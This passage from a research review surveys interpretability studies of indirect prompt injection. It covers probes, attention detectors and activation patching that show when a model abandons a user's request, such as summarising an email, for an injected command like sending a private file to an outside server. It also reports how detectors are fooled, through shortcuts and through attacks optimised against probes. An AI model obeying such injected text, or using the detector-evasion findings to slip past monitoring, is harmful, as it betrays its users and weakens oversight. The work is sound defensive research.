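Models mostly used different attention heads for instructions and examples. Of the top 20 heads for each, only seven were the same in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. The top heads for examples had average effects about two to five times as large as those for instructions, which suggests that models use more heads to interpret an instruction. Adding both vectors usually raised accuracy more than adding either one. However, in some models adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the gain may come from a larger change to the activations rather than from extra information.

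Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found more overlap by looking for a different kind of head. They translated each head's output into vocabulary and kept the heads whose top words described the task, such as "opposite" and "reverse" for antonyms. On average, 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or examples. Copying their outputs into a prompt that didn't state the task restored between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Both findings can be true, since models seem to use some components for both instructions and examples and others for only one of them. Results from examples may therefore carry over only partly to the email request.

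Yang and colleagues also show that a model can perform the wrong task even without an attacker. One prompt read "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The intended task was to name the maker, but North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country, and the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". In prompts like this, the heads for "maker" tended to respond more weakly and those for "country" more strongly. In other failed prompts, strengthening the heads for the intended task corrected some of the errors. Competition between tasks can evidently be a matter of degree. The misleading item here was one of the examples, though, so the model was right to treat it as evidence about the task, which would not be true of an email.

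### At the last token of the instruction

Davidson and colleagues took their vectors from the final input token, after the question, so their results don't show what the model had formed by the end of the instruction. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) examined that point in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, asking whether models process an instruction "eagerly", before they reach the text it applies to, or "just-in-time", together with that text or after it.

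Their prompts gave an instruction first and then a query, such as an adjective or the name of an animal. The researchers saved activations at the instruction's last token, usually a full stop. They then ran the model on the query alone, with a filler token in front, and replaced the filler's activations at one or two layers with the saved ones. Because of the causal mask, the saved activations could not depend on the query. This setup is much closer to the email case, with the query in place of the email.

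A probe could identify the task from these activations more than 98% of the time, even though each instruction came in 200 different wordings. Bigoulaeva and colleagues measured the effect of copying with the reciprocal rank of the right answer, which is 1 if it is the model's first choice, ½ if it is the second, and so on. The table gives the largest average gain from patching one or two layers in 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models.

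| Instruction | Before instruction training | After training on sample replies | After training on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the antonym | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Give the comparative form | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Give the animal's typical colour | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Say whether the animal can fly | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

These gains are small. Moving the right answer from tenth place to fourth would add 0.15. On four harder tasks, such as detecting sarcasm, the largest gain in either of the two instruction-trained 1-billion-parameter models was 0.01. The copied activations seem to have pushed the model towards the task, but usually not enough for it to perform the task.

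Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that instruction processing is eager. Their evidence shows that by the end of the instruction the model has encoded the task in a form with some causal effect, but not that it has finished processing the instruction. This is compatible with what Li and colleagues found at the colon before the answer. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also used a looser standard, counting any improvement in rank, while Li and colleagues counted only exact correct answers.

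Patching two layers together often had a larger effect than the sum of patching each one alone. Bigoulaeva and colleagues take this as a sign that the layers interact, and that testing one layer at a time can underestimate a representation. But for antonyms, in the model trained on sample replies, patching layer 3 alone did as well as any pair, while for the two animal tasks the best results all came from pairs.

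They also traced which tokens had the most influential paths to the answer. The instruction about flying has two sentences, and the second only specifies that the output should be "yes" or "no". The most influential token was the full stop after the first sentence, when the model had already read a complete instruction. A model that reads "Summarise this email." might likewise condense the request at the full stop, before the email begins.

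### Over the length of a document

In these experiments, the text after the instruction was a word or a few sentences, while an email thread can run to thousands of tokens. The closest work on long contexts measures attention, behaviour or general patterns in the activations. It does not test whether a transferable representation of an instruction persists across that much text.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) analyses how models forget their prompt as the context grows. If a model spread its attention evenly, the prompt's share would shrink in inverse proportion to the context's length. A 20-token request would get 10% of the attention at 200 tokens and 1% at 2,000. Real models don't spread attention evenly, and the paper warns that attention weights alone are a misleading measure of forgetting. But adding a constant to the prompt's attention scores removed or even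 reversed the forgetting, which supports dilution of attention as a cause.

*Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about prompts with several tasks in sequence. Models forgot the earlier tasks more, even though the whole sequence was still in the context, because attention gave less weight to more distant material. An assistant could therefore drift from the user's request in a long thread even without an attack.

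Models forget some kinds of instruction more often than others. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) gave models formatting rules along with another task. The models followed rules about what to avoid, such as not using commas, at or near 100% of the time. They were much more likely to forget rules that applied only at the end of the response, hundreds of tokens later, such as finishing with an exact phrase. A request to summarise an email resembles these end-of-response rules because it has no visible effect until the email is over, whereas a rule against commas matters at every token. However, the text between the instruction and the point where it applied was the model's own answer, not a document somebody else had written.

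*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) seems to be evidence against this. Late in a long context, the task's identity and the current token together explained most of the variation in the model's activations. But the models in that work inferred the task from the context itself, and did so more fully as they read on. When a user asks for a summary of an email about a late delivery, the email gives no further evidence of the task.

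### What the timing implies for commitment

For simple tasks, there is good evidence that models commit in the weak sense. Bigoulaeva and colleagues could identify the task from the model's representation at the end of the instruction, before the model had processed anything else, and that representation had some influence on the answer.

The middle sense has support only in favourable conditions. Li and colleagues could read the task at almost every format token, but their prompts demonstrated it again with every example, whereas the user in the email case states it once. These experiments don't test whether "summarise" stays readable through a long email and then through an instruction to do something else.

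A model that forms its task representation just in time could still be committed in the strong sense, because that sense requires the request alone to determine the action, however late the model works out what to do. A model could reassemble "summarise" at the final input token every time, drawing only on the request. But at least for the tasks that Li and colleagues studied, the timing does rule out the simplest way a strong commitment could work, in which the model forms a usable representation once and keeps it active until it acts. Any protection would instead have to come from the step that reassembles the task, after the model has read the injected line.

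None of these experiments put hostile text in the prompt, so they did not test that step under attack. Most also used tasks with one-word answers, and the two that established the method taught every task by example. An instruction like "Summarise this email" has no single right answer to score, and the model must keep a representation of the task for a whole paragraph of output.

Patching one token at a time can also miss a representation that the model spreads over several tokens or layers, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that researchers have obtained better task vectors by combining activations from several layers and several arrows. If a researcher copies the keys and values for every token of the request, at every layer, the patch cannot fail, because the new run has everything the original run had from the request.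 This is why Pustovit got identical answers from stored paragraphs. A failed patch at a single token therefore shows only that the model has not condensed the whole task into that activation. The request may still influence the model, and measuring how much influence remains after a hostile email requires an experiment that includes one.

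## What changes inside the model as it reads untrusted text

An email cannot change the activations at the tokens of the request before it, so any effect it has on the model must appear at later tokens. Researchers mostly look for this effect in the activations at the final input token, though some look at the injected tokens. Measuring activations alone can show that an internal state accompanies an attack, but not that the state makes the attack succeed.

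A probe at these tokens might detect that the email contains an injected instruction, that the model is treating the line about the invoice as an instruction, or that the model is about to follow it. Each can happen without the next. The model might represent the line as out of place in a supplier's email without treating it as an instruction, or treat it as an instruction without following it.

### The change that TaskTracker measures

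The before-and-after comparison that Abdelnabi and colleagues released in 2024, under the name TaskTracker, is an early method of this kind. For the last token, it computes at each layer:

difference = activation after the request and the document − activation after the request alone

The subtraction gives every request its own baseline, so one classifier can handle requests that it never saw in training.

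The researchers built more than 500,000 examples by pairing questions and general tasks, such as translation, with paragraphs of text. They inserted a second task at the beginning, middle or end of some paragraphs. In the training data, the inserted tasks were harmless, such as trivia questions. The test data contained jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training), malicious requests and programming tasks. It also included longer documents and prompts in which users asked for two things at once. The AUC scores of at least 0.99 mentioned earlier come from this unfamiliar test data, on models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen document with an injection higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

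Before each measurement, the researchers wrapped the text in a prompt that told the model to begin by listing every request it was about to carry out. They recorded the activation just before the model started the list, hoping this would make its current tasks stand out. In a preliminary test on Mistral 7B, single-layer classifiers did as well without the prompt, so the signal doesn't seem to depend on it. But the main results describe a model that is about to write a list, which can include both the user's task and the injected one.

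The subtraction is another reason a detectable change doesn't show that the model has lost the original task. Suppose, as a simplification, that an activation is a sum of parts, with s for summarising, c for the email's ordinary content and f for forwarding the invoice. When the model has read only the request, the activation is s.

| | Activation after the email | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Clean email | s + c | c |
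| Injected line, original task kept | s + c + f | c + f |
| Injected line, original task lost | c + f | c + f − s |

A classifier can separate clean emails from injected ones by detecting f alone, so it would flag an injected email whether or not the model still represented the task of summarising. To test whether the model still represented that task, a researcher would need a probe for the user's task, trained on clean documents and tested on documents with an injection.

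Abdelnabi and colleagues checked whether their classifiers were responding only to certain words. They put the same questions into documents in two ways, as requests to the model and as ordinary prose such as "you may be wondering". On the smaller Phi-3 model, a classifier at layer 7 barely distinguished the two, with an AUC of 0.58, but one at layer 15 scored 0.99. So the activations in the higher layers reflect whether the document phrases a question as an instruction.

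The user's prompt also affects the size of the change. To measure the change, the researchers trained a small network to turn the two readings into a distance. On Mixtral 8x7B, the average distance was 0.55 for clean documents and 1.57 for documents with an injection. They then had the model summarise real ChatGPT conversations, which are full of users' requests. When the prompt said only that the text was a conversation, the distance was 1.15. When it strongly emphasised ignoring any instructions in the conversation, the distance fell to 0.54, about the same as for clean documents.

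The conversations were the same each time, so the trusted text had changed how the model represented the requests in them. This is a kind of early influence, but not commitment in the strong sense, because the distances for injected tasks were similar whether or not the model later carried them out.

These checks suggest that TaskTracker detects something close to the model treating text as an instruction. Abdelnabi and colleagues are less sure, because detection already worked well in fairly low layers. They think the activations may capture structural features, such as where instructions occur in the context, rather than the meaning of the tasks.

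### Presence without obedience

A probe can also score well by learning a shortcut. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) examines a probe for agents that operate computers and process both images and text. The probe distinguished visible injections from clean cases with an AUC of 0.998, but its AUC for distinguishing them from scrambled controls was 0.489, slightly worse than guessing. It gave the scrambled controls an average score of 0.997 and the real injections 0.966, so it was evidently not responding to what the injections meant.

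Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, took more precautions against shortcuts. They collected tens of thousands of runs per model from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks while attackers place instructions in the tool results. They trained probes to predict, from the activation just before each agent turn, whether the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of what the agent did next. In the hardest test, the environment, the type of attack and the agent's system prompt were all absent from the probe's training data.

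Across eight models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the probes' AUC in that test was between 0.93 and 0.98. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best layer for each model using the same test data. Probes trained on little data also showed signs of relying on shortcuts, since they did much better on familiar cases than on new ones. This gap narrowed as the researchers added training examples.

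The signal persisted when attacks succeeded. Dong and colleagues used another language model to rewrite injections repeatedly until the agent obeyed them. The probes detected these successful attacks without retraining, with an AUC of 0.999 on Qwen3-8B and 0.992 on Gemma-4-31B. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap. Wen and colleagues found a similar gap across layers, with attacks becoming readable well below the layers where patching changed the model's behaviour.

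Probes could detect the presence of hidden instructions even in base models, which have learned only to predict text. They scored 0.96 on the base version of Qwen3-8B and 0.95 on that of Qwen3.5-9B. Yet *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) notes that the base version of Llama-3.1-8B doesn't respond to hidden instructions the way the instruction-trained version does. A model can evidently register an odd line in an email without being disposed to act on it.

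Dong and colleagues also investigated what their probes were tracking. They wrote 128 statements, such as "A tool output contains a directive about how I should respond", and asked the model to make a two-way choice about each one at the start of its reasoning. They ranked the statements by how closely the model's answers followed the probe's scores and how well those answers predicted an injection. The plain statement that there was a risk of prompt injection didn't rank first for any model.

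For the three models with the lowest attack success rates (1.6% on average), the top statement was about injected instructions influencing the model's own planned response. For the other five (13.6% on average), the top statement was about the untrusted text itself. Models may resist attacks better when they connect an injection to what they are about to do, but eight models are too few to establish this.

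### Attention shifting from the request to the injected line

In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) measured how much attention each head directs from the final input token to the original instruction. In some heads, this attention drops sharply when the data contains an injected instruction, and shifts to that instruction instead. They call this the distraction effect.

To find the affected heads, they used 30 sentences written by GPT-4, with and without a simple injected instruction. They kept a head if its attention to the original instruction met this condition:

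(mean without injection − 4 × standard deviation) > (mean with injection + 4 × standard deviation)

Suppose a head gives the original instruction 0.60 of its attention on clean data and 0.20 under attack, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.04. The left side is 0.48, which is greater than the right side, 0.36, so the head qualifies. The detector averages attention to the instruction over all qualifying heads and raises an alarm when the average is low. With heads chosen on these artificial sentences, the detector also worked on two public collections of attacks, in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and improved AUC by up to 10% over earlier detectors.

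Types of attack that succeeded more often also drew more attention away from the original instruction. Hung and colleagues think this distraction effect is why models follow injected instructions. However, their data only show a correlation across types of attack, and given how attention is computed, the original instruction could lose most of its share and still determine the output.

The finding suggests that early commitment may not be enough to keep the model on its task. Even if the model had settled on summarising by the end of the request, it would still have to retrieve that decision at the final input token by attending to earlier tokens. A drop in attention to the request could therefore also weaken the decision's influence.

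### The role the model assigns to a line

The invoice line is most dangerous if the model treats it as something the user said. Ye and colleagues built probes to measure which role a model assigns to each token.

Ordinary chat data would be poor training material for such probes because text with the user label nearly always sounds like a user, so a probe could learn the style instead of the label. Ye and colleagues therefore took web text that contained no instructions and put each passage under five different labels: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning. Since the words were the same under every label, a probe could succeed only by detecting the label's effect on the activations.

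They then ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening with the model gpt-oss-20b. With the correct labels, the probe assigned the model's reasoning to the reasoning role with an average probability of 85%. That probability was 83% when they removed all the labels and 85% when they put the whole conversation under the user label. In the last case, the probability for the user role was only 2%. The probe had learned only from labels, but it was responding to style even when the label contradicted it.

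An instruction injected into an email usually sounds like a user but carries the tool label. To test that combination, Ye and colleagues put the users' messages from 200 real conversations under the tool label. In four models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters, the probes gave the user role an average probability of 76–88%, and the tool role never more than 20%. The researchers conclude that label and style affect the same internal feature, and that style affects it more. This is probably because label and style almost always agree in training, so models see few examples where they conflict.

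Position also affects how the model represents trusted text. In the probe measurements, the further a token was from the start of the context, the less the model represented it as part of the system prompt. Adding system labels did not change this.

Ye and colleagues then ran 1,000 attacks on an agent whose task was to summarise a web page. Every attack used the same injected command, which told the agent to send a private file to an outside server, and only the surrounding text varied. Before the model generated anything, they measured how strongly it represented the command's tokens as coming from the user. In the lowest band of this score, 2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 70% in the highest. The score still predicted success among attacks that claimed to come from the same role.

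This matters for early commitment because an assistant must sometimes change tasks. A user who asks for a summary may then write "actually, translate it instead", and the assistant should switch. A useful commitment would have to give way to later messages from the user but not to text in the email, so it would depend on the model telling them apart. If the model takes the invoice line for a message from the user, it may drop the summary for the same reason it would rightly do so at the user's request.

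Whether the probes measure what makes the model obey is in dispute. Mogford, a security tester who repeated part of the work on gpt-oss-20b and described it on the forum LessWrong, got results in the same direction for attacks that imitate the model's reasoning. But once Mogford held the style of the attack constant, the probe's score no longer predicted success. About 95% of the difference in activations between the imitations and plainly worded versions lay outside the directions the probes measure. Mogford compares the probe to a thermometer, which can be used to identify who is ill without measuring the cause. The replication used only 16 harmful questions, and Mogford's attempts to change the activations directly were inconclusive.

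One of the paper's authors replied that the probes do measure an effect of role confusion and not its source. The author considers the agent experiment stronger evidence, because the command stayed the same while the surrounding text changed its apparent role. This holds only if the surrounding text affects obedience only by changing the command's apparent role. The text might also make the command seem more urgent or more relevant to the job, which could raise both the score and the success rate.

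### Predicting which instruction wins

Another approach is to label each attack by what the model did and train a probe to predict that label. *Do Large Language Models Encode Instruction Overwrites?* (2026) reports that linear probes can distinguish runs where a model executes its original task from runs where it executes the injected instruction. This signal therefore concerns obedience more directly than TaskTracker's does. It also carried over to other models, to attacks with different wording and goals, and to established benchmarks.

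Some success at this is unsurprising, because a model that follows the request in one run and the email in another must differ internally between the two runs by the time it answers. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a related kind of conflict, in which the system prompt gives one instruction and the user's message gives an incompatible one, such as answering in the data format JSON or in plain prose. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of these conflicts.

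For Llama-3.1-8B, a baseline using only features of the prompt (the type of conflict, the style of each instruction and which side gave which one) correctly predicted which instruction the model would follow 80% of the time. A probe at the final input token was right 97% of the time, and probes on two other models beat the same kind of baseline by 16 and 20 percentage points. The activations therefore contain information about the outcome beyond these features. However, the conflicts were mostly about format and style, and both parties had some authority. The model had also read both instructions before its activations were measured, so the result doesn't show when it chose between them.

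Balp-Straffon and colleagues also fitted their probes in three ways. All three predicted the winner, with accuracies from 81% to 97%, but the directions they found in the activations had little in common, so an accurate probe doesn't necessarily identify the feature the model uses.

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, trained separate probes for presence and obedience on the same measurements. For every attention head, they calculated how the final input token divides its attention between the instructions and the untrusted data:

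ratio = attention to instructions / (attention to instructions + attention to data)

In the earlier numerical example, the injected line lowers this ratio from 0.73 to 0.24. The presence probe was trained on both clean and attacked prompts. The obedience probe was trained only on attacked prompts, labelled by whether the model had followed the injection, so it couldn't succeed just by detecting an attack.

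Across six models and four tasks, the presence probe detected injections with an AUC of 1.000. Its score predicted which attacks the model would obey with an AUC of only 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the obedience probe. The two probes also relied on largely different heads. On Qwen3-8B, about ten heads were enough to detect an injection, while the obedience probe typically used 100 to 300. Part of that difference arose because the researchers penalised extra heads much more heavily in the presence probe. But the obedience probe gradually got worse as they removed heads, so its signal seems to be spread across more of them.

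With the plainest prompt for one task, Qwen3-8B resisted 322 of 500 attacks unaided, but a system that blocks every detected injection would have refused all 322. Combining the two probes reduced the refusals to 12.4% of those cases, while 1.6% of all attacks got through and succeeded. In another setting, Qin and colleagues optimised attacks against the obedience probe, and 24% of these got through and succeeded.

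They also averaged the obedience probe's predictions over many attacks to score how well different prompts protected the task. Marking the boundary between instructions and data did not reliably protect it. Repeating the task after the untrusted data and adding an explicit safety rule helped most consistently, cutting the attack success rate by 30 to 70 percentage points in most cases. If models had firmly settled their task before reading the data, these additions would have had no such vulnerability to reduce.

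### What five detectors respond to

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five ways of reading a model's internal states on the same prompts. They used a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters and a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion. Each model received 2,000 attacks; 800 succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma. Gupta and Tembey compared the successful and failed attacks separately with the same 1,000 harmless prompts.

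Three of the methods were Attention Tracker, Dong and colleagues' probe, and a version of the role probes that measured how much the injected text resembled a system prompt. The fourth, PIShield, is a linear classifier at the final input token, trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones. The fifth, the Jacobian lens, translates activations into words the model may be about to use. Gupta and Tembey used it to look for concepts related to attacks. The table gives the AUC for each group of attacks.

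| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role probes | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe (Dong) | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and the Jacobian lens were better at detecting failed attacks, and the other three methods at detecting successful ones. On Gemma, the Jacobian lens could barely distinguish a successful attack from a harmless prompt. Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield and the Jacobian lens detect the model's recognition of an attack, which can be strongest when the attack is blatant and the model rejects it. The other three may detect the injected text's influence on the upcoming response. Attention Tracker, the most consistent at detecting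 successful attacks, measures where the final input token draws information from.

Some of the pattern may come from how the researchers assembled the attacks. To get more successes, they replaced some failed attacks with reworked versions that succeeded. These made up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma, so a detector might have responded to features of the reworking. On Qwen they made up only 7%, yet the methods divided the same way, so the reworking is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

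A probe's training goal doesn't fully explain the division either. PIShield's probe and Dong and colleagues' probe were both trained to detect whether an injection is present, and both read the model just before it responds, but they fall on opposite sides of the division. A probe trained to detect presence may therefore also pick up signs of influence, depending on its training data and the layer it reads.

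Models often fail to act against an injection even when they explicitly recognize the risk. Gupta and Tembey cite Dong and colleagues' analysis of 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just received an injection and the probe had detected it. In 47% of them, the model identified the risk in its written reasoning but took no defensive action. In another 31%, its reasoning didn't mention the risk.

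## Where an intervention changes which instruction is followed

A model can recognise an injected instruction and still follow it, so reading its activations doesn't show which ones determine its behaviour. To find out, researchers change an activation and see whether the output changes. Most make the change at the final input token, after the model has read the whole input. Their results therefore show more about how an attack takes effect than about what the model had committed to before it read the injected text.

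### Replacing the final activation after an attack

Wen and colleagues studied five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters: three Qwen models, Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B. A system prompt told each model to act as a customer service agent for an invented company, AcmeCorp, and to politely decline unrelated questions. Unlike in the email case, the system prompt was the trusted text and the user was the attacker. Some user messages bluntly told the model to drop its instructions, and others hid the same demand in a story.

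The researchers sorted the runs into compliant ones, where the model broke its assigned role, and resistant ones, where it refused the attack. For each layer, they averaged the final input token's activation over the resistant runs. They then replaced the activation at that token and layer in each compliant run with the average and checked whether the model now refused. The flip rate is the share of compliant runs that changed to refusals.

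A probe could detect an attack from the first layer up, but patching had little effect in roughly the lowest two-fifths of each model's layers. Above that, the flip rate rose to a peak 63% to 91% of the way up, depending on the model. The reported peak rates ranged from 77% in Phi-3-mini to 92% in Qwen3-4B.

Any large change to an activation might disrupt a model, so Wen and colleagues also tested prompts for which Qwen3-4B's sampled answers sometimes obeyed the attack and sometimes refused it. Without a patch, the model refused 57% of the time. Patching in the resistant average at layer 24 raised this to 93%, the compliant average barely changed it, at 54%, and a random vector of matched size lowered it to 15%. The effect therefore depends on what the new activation contains. These prompts also show that whether a model obeys may not be fixed even at the final input token, since sampled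 answers to the same prompt differed although the activations there were identical.

The model may work out whether to comply before layer 24, since most of the signal at that layer evidently arrived from lower layers. Replacing the layer's whole activation flipped 90% of runs. In the same comparison, replacing only the output of its attention step flipped 21%, as did replacing only the output of the step that processes each token separately. Wen and colleagues call layer 24 a "leverage point" rather than the place where the model first computes the decision.

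The experiment also counts refusal as resistance. The system prompt told the model to decline unrelated questions, so a patch that restored the assigned role would look the same as one that merely triggered a refusal. An email assistant that refused to do anything would resist the invoice line, but it would not return to the user's task.

### Where the late peak weakens or disappears

The flip rates depend heavily on the attacks. For Qwen3-4B, the peak flip rate fell to 12% on a varied mix of attacks from two public collections, though it still occurred at layer 24. On two collections with more uniform wording, the peaks were 66% and 70%.

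The main test of indirect injection used 600 prompts on 300 topics, with the attack inside a mock search result. Qwen3-4B obeyed the attack in 150 of them. Patching in the average activation from this set's resistant runs flipped at most 43% of the obedient runs, at the top layer, where a random vector of matched size also flipped 43%. Wen and colleagues think averaging over so many topics blurred the difference between resisting and complying. In a smaller pilot, they instead used the resistant average from the direct attacks. It flipped 42 of 44 obedient runs at layer 24, compared with 16% for the pilot's own resistant average. The upper layers therefore seem to matter for indirect attacks too, but the activation that flipped these runs came from runs in which the model had refused a direct attack.

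Wen and colleagues tested Mistral 7B as an agent on two benchmarks that put attacks in tool results, and patching one token did no better than a random vector at any layer. When Qwen3-4B reasoned in writing before answering, the effect peaked at only 21%. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, it peaked at 6%, against 4% for a random vector. In agents and reasoning models, the choice of which instruction to follow may build up over many generated tokens, so that no single activation controls it.

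### Separating an instruction's role from its format

The AcmeCorp patches replaced entire activations. Yu and colleagues tried to isolate one part of the information in them, which they call source role: whether a command is there for the model to carry out or only as data. Real instructions and data also tend to differ in quotation marks, length and position, so a probe could appear to detect source role while relying on those cues.

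To keep the probes from relying on quotation marks, the researchers put each command into four kinds of message. The user asked the model either to execute the command or to summarise a note containing it, and the command appeared with or without quotation marks. With 60 commands and six families of wording, this gave 1,440 prompts per model. The hardest test reversed the link between quotation marks and the command's role between training and testing, so a probe that had learned the punctuation would fail. The probes' AUC was 0.92 on both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, while a classifier that used only features such as length and punctuation scored 0.51.

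In these prompts, the user's words before the command determine its role. The probe at the final input token therefore shows that the model still has information about the request after reading the command, which supports commitment in the middle sense. But the commands were harmless, and the messages were short and contained no attempt to override the user.

Yu and colleagues then tested whether changing the role signal changes what the model does. They wrote 100 pairs of requests, one asking about the weather and the other for a calculation, and told the model to reply with only the name of the right tool. These prompts contained no injections. At the final input token, they replaced either the part of the activation along the role direction (the average for instructions minus the average for data, from separate examples) or everything else:

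new activation = h + P(h′ − h), or h + (I − P)(h′ − h)

Here h is the original activation, h′ is the activation from the other request, I leaves a vector unchanged, and P keeps only the part of a vector along the role direction.

In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, replacing the part along the role direction at layers 18 to 22 changed the choice of tool in 82–98% of pairs, while replacing everything else changed it in 4–7%. At layers 8, 12 and 16, neither replacement ever changed the choice.

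The role direction's large effect here is odd because both requests in each pair were genuine instructions, so they had the same role and differed only in the tool they called for. The direction may therefore also carry information about which action to take. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the two requests differ in more than role, and that the patches don't show how an unedited model uses the direction.

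### Swapping hijacked and resisted agent runs

To study attacks, Yu and colleagues used the Slack tasks in AgentDojo, in which an agent works in a messaging service. They paired runs that had the same user task and the same frame around the tool result, but in which the agent had obeyed the injected instruction in one run and ignored it in the other. They then swapped the activations at the final input token.

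The swap had its largest effect at layer 20. Putting an activation from a hijacked run into a resisted run raised the attack success rate to 65%, and putting one from a resisted run into a hijacked run lowered it to 15%. Three controls on the resisted runs (a random direction, an unrelated activation from the same layer, and a swap at a different token) gave attack success rates of 6–8%. Swapping the whole activation also transfers every other difference between the two runs, so the result doesn't show that source role caused the effect.

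In another test, the researchers edited activations without a donor run. They computed the average difference in activations between hijacked and resisted runs, which gave them a direction pointing toward hijacking. If an activation lay further along this direction than the average for harmless prompts, they reduced its component in that direction. They applied the same edit at different tokens in 96 runs per model, at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 22 in Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the attack success rates.

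| Token edited | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 83% |
| Final input token | 31% | 33% |
| Injected text | 28% | 30% |
| Random token in the context | 83% | 82% |

Editing the injected text worked about as well as editing the final input token. The attack therefore seems to depend on what the model computes while reading the injected instruction, not just at the final token. The comparison did not isolate the tokens of the user's request, which would bear most directly on early commitment.

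The role direction from the tool experiment did not transfer to these attacks. On a separate set of 240 Slack runs, the attack success rate was 34% with an edit along that direction and 35% without an edit. Editing along the direction computed from hijacked and resisted Slack runs lowered the rate to 21%. Ye and colleagues found that role confusion predicts which attacks succeed, but this result casts doubt on whether correcting one general role signal would stop those attacks.

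Single-token edits at higher layers also worked less well in longer runs. With an edit at layer 24, 25% of attacks on Qwen succeeded in one-step runs, but 84% succeeded in runs of three or more steps, compared with 39% for an edit at layer 20. Extending the layer-24 edit to every token of the tool result reduced the overall attack success rate from 54% to 32%. The injected text stays in the context, so after an edit at one token, the model may still be able to attend to the rest of it again. A fixed edit also did not protect Llama from adaptive attacks, which succeeded 26% of the time without it and 27% with it.

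### Blocking attention to the injected text

If the final input token collects the injected instruction through attention, blocking that attention should stop some attacks. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *IterInject* on Qwen3.5-27B, using 28 successful attacks from AgentDojo. They blocked the model's attention to the injected text in one range of layers at a time and counted how often its tool calls changed.

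Blocking layers 31 to 47 reversed 9 of the 28 attacks (32%), compared with 4 (14%) for layers 3 to 27 and 3 (11%) for layers 51 to 63. The middle-to-upper layers therefore had the largest effect, even though the lowest range was wider. But they reversed only five more attacks than the lowest range, which could be chance, and no range reversed most of the attacks. Tokens after the injected text may have picked up its content in other layers, in which case blocking one range would not remove it.

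Chen and colleagues also lowered the attention scores of the injected text in layers 31 to 47 without blocking it completely. Subtracting 5 from a score reduces its exponential to less than 1% of its former value. In the earlier numerical example, this would cut the injected line's share of attention from 67% to about 1%. Subtracting 5 reversed only 6 of the 28 attacks, and subtracting 10 reversed 10. Adding 10 to the scores in 32 attacks that had failed changed the outcome in 15 of them.

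They swapped activations in the same layers between an earlier and a later version of each attack, which changed the behaviour in only one or two of 28 pairs, depending on the direction of the swap. They conclude that the later versions worked by drawing more attention rather than by changing how the model represents the situation. Yu and colleagues found a much larger effect, but the reason is unclear because the two studies used different models, layers and ways of pairing runs.

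### Conflicts between the system prompt and the user

Two studies of Llama-3.1-8B looked at explicit conflicts between the system prompt and the user's message. These conflicts are easier to study than attacks because both instructions are short and a program can usually check which one the model followed. But the user has some authority, so following the user is not always a failure in the way that following instructions in an email would be.

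Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, trained probes at the final input token to predict whether the model would follow the system prompt, the user or neither when the two conflicted over things like language, word count or keyword use. The probes' accuracy rose steeply in the lower layers and levelled off around layer 10 of 32. Zeng takes this as a sign that the model quickly represents which side it will obey. Some of the accuracy probably comes from recognising the type of conflict, since Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that features of the prompt alone often predicted which instruction was followed in the conflicts they tested.

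Zeng also measured how much each instruction's tokens contributed, through attention, to the first word of the answer. The system prompt's instruction contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5% of the system–user conflicts. In 26%, the two contributions were in opposite directions, so both instructions were still affecting the output when the model produced that word.

Zeng could read the outcome by layer 10 but did not find a way to control it. The model usually deferred to instructions that claimed majority support, so Zeng computed the difference between its average activations for conflicts involving such claims and for system–user conflicts. Adding this difference at layer 12 should have made the model favour the system prompt. The test used one question about China's capital, with either the system prompt or the user message asking for fewer than five words and the other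 asking for more than thirty. Steering shortened the answers in both arrangements, and a random vector also shortened them in one. Zeng interprets this as stronger instruction-following regardless of role, but a tendency towards short answers would also explain it.

Balp-Straffon and colleagues had more success at the same layer. They trained a probe for each of four conflicts, such as bulleted versus numbered lists, and added the average of the four probe directions to the activations as the model generated its answer. Compliance with the system prompt rose from 13.2% to 53.0%. They counted only coherent answers, because under one setting 98% of the outputs were repetition loops, and some of these would otherwise have counted as compliance.

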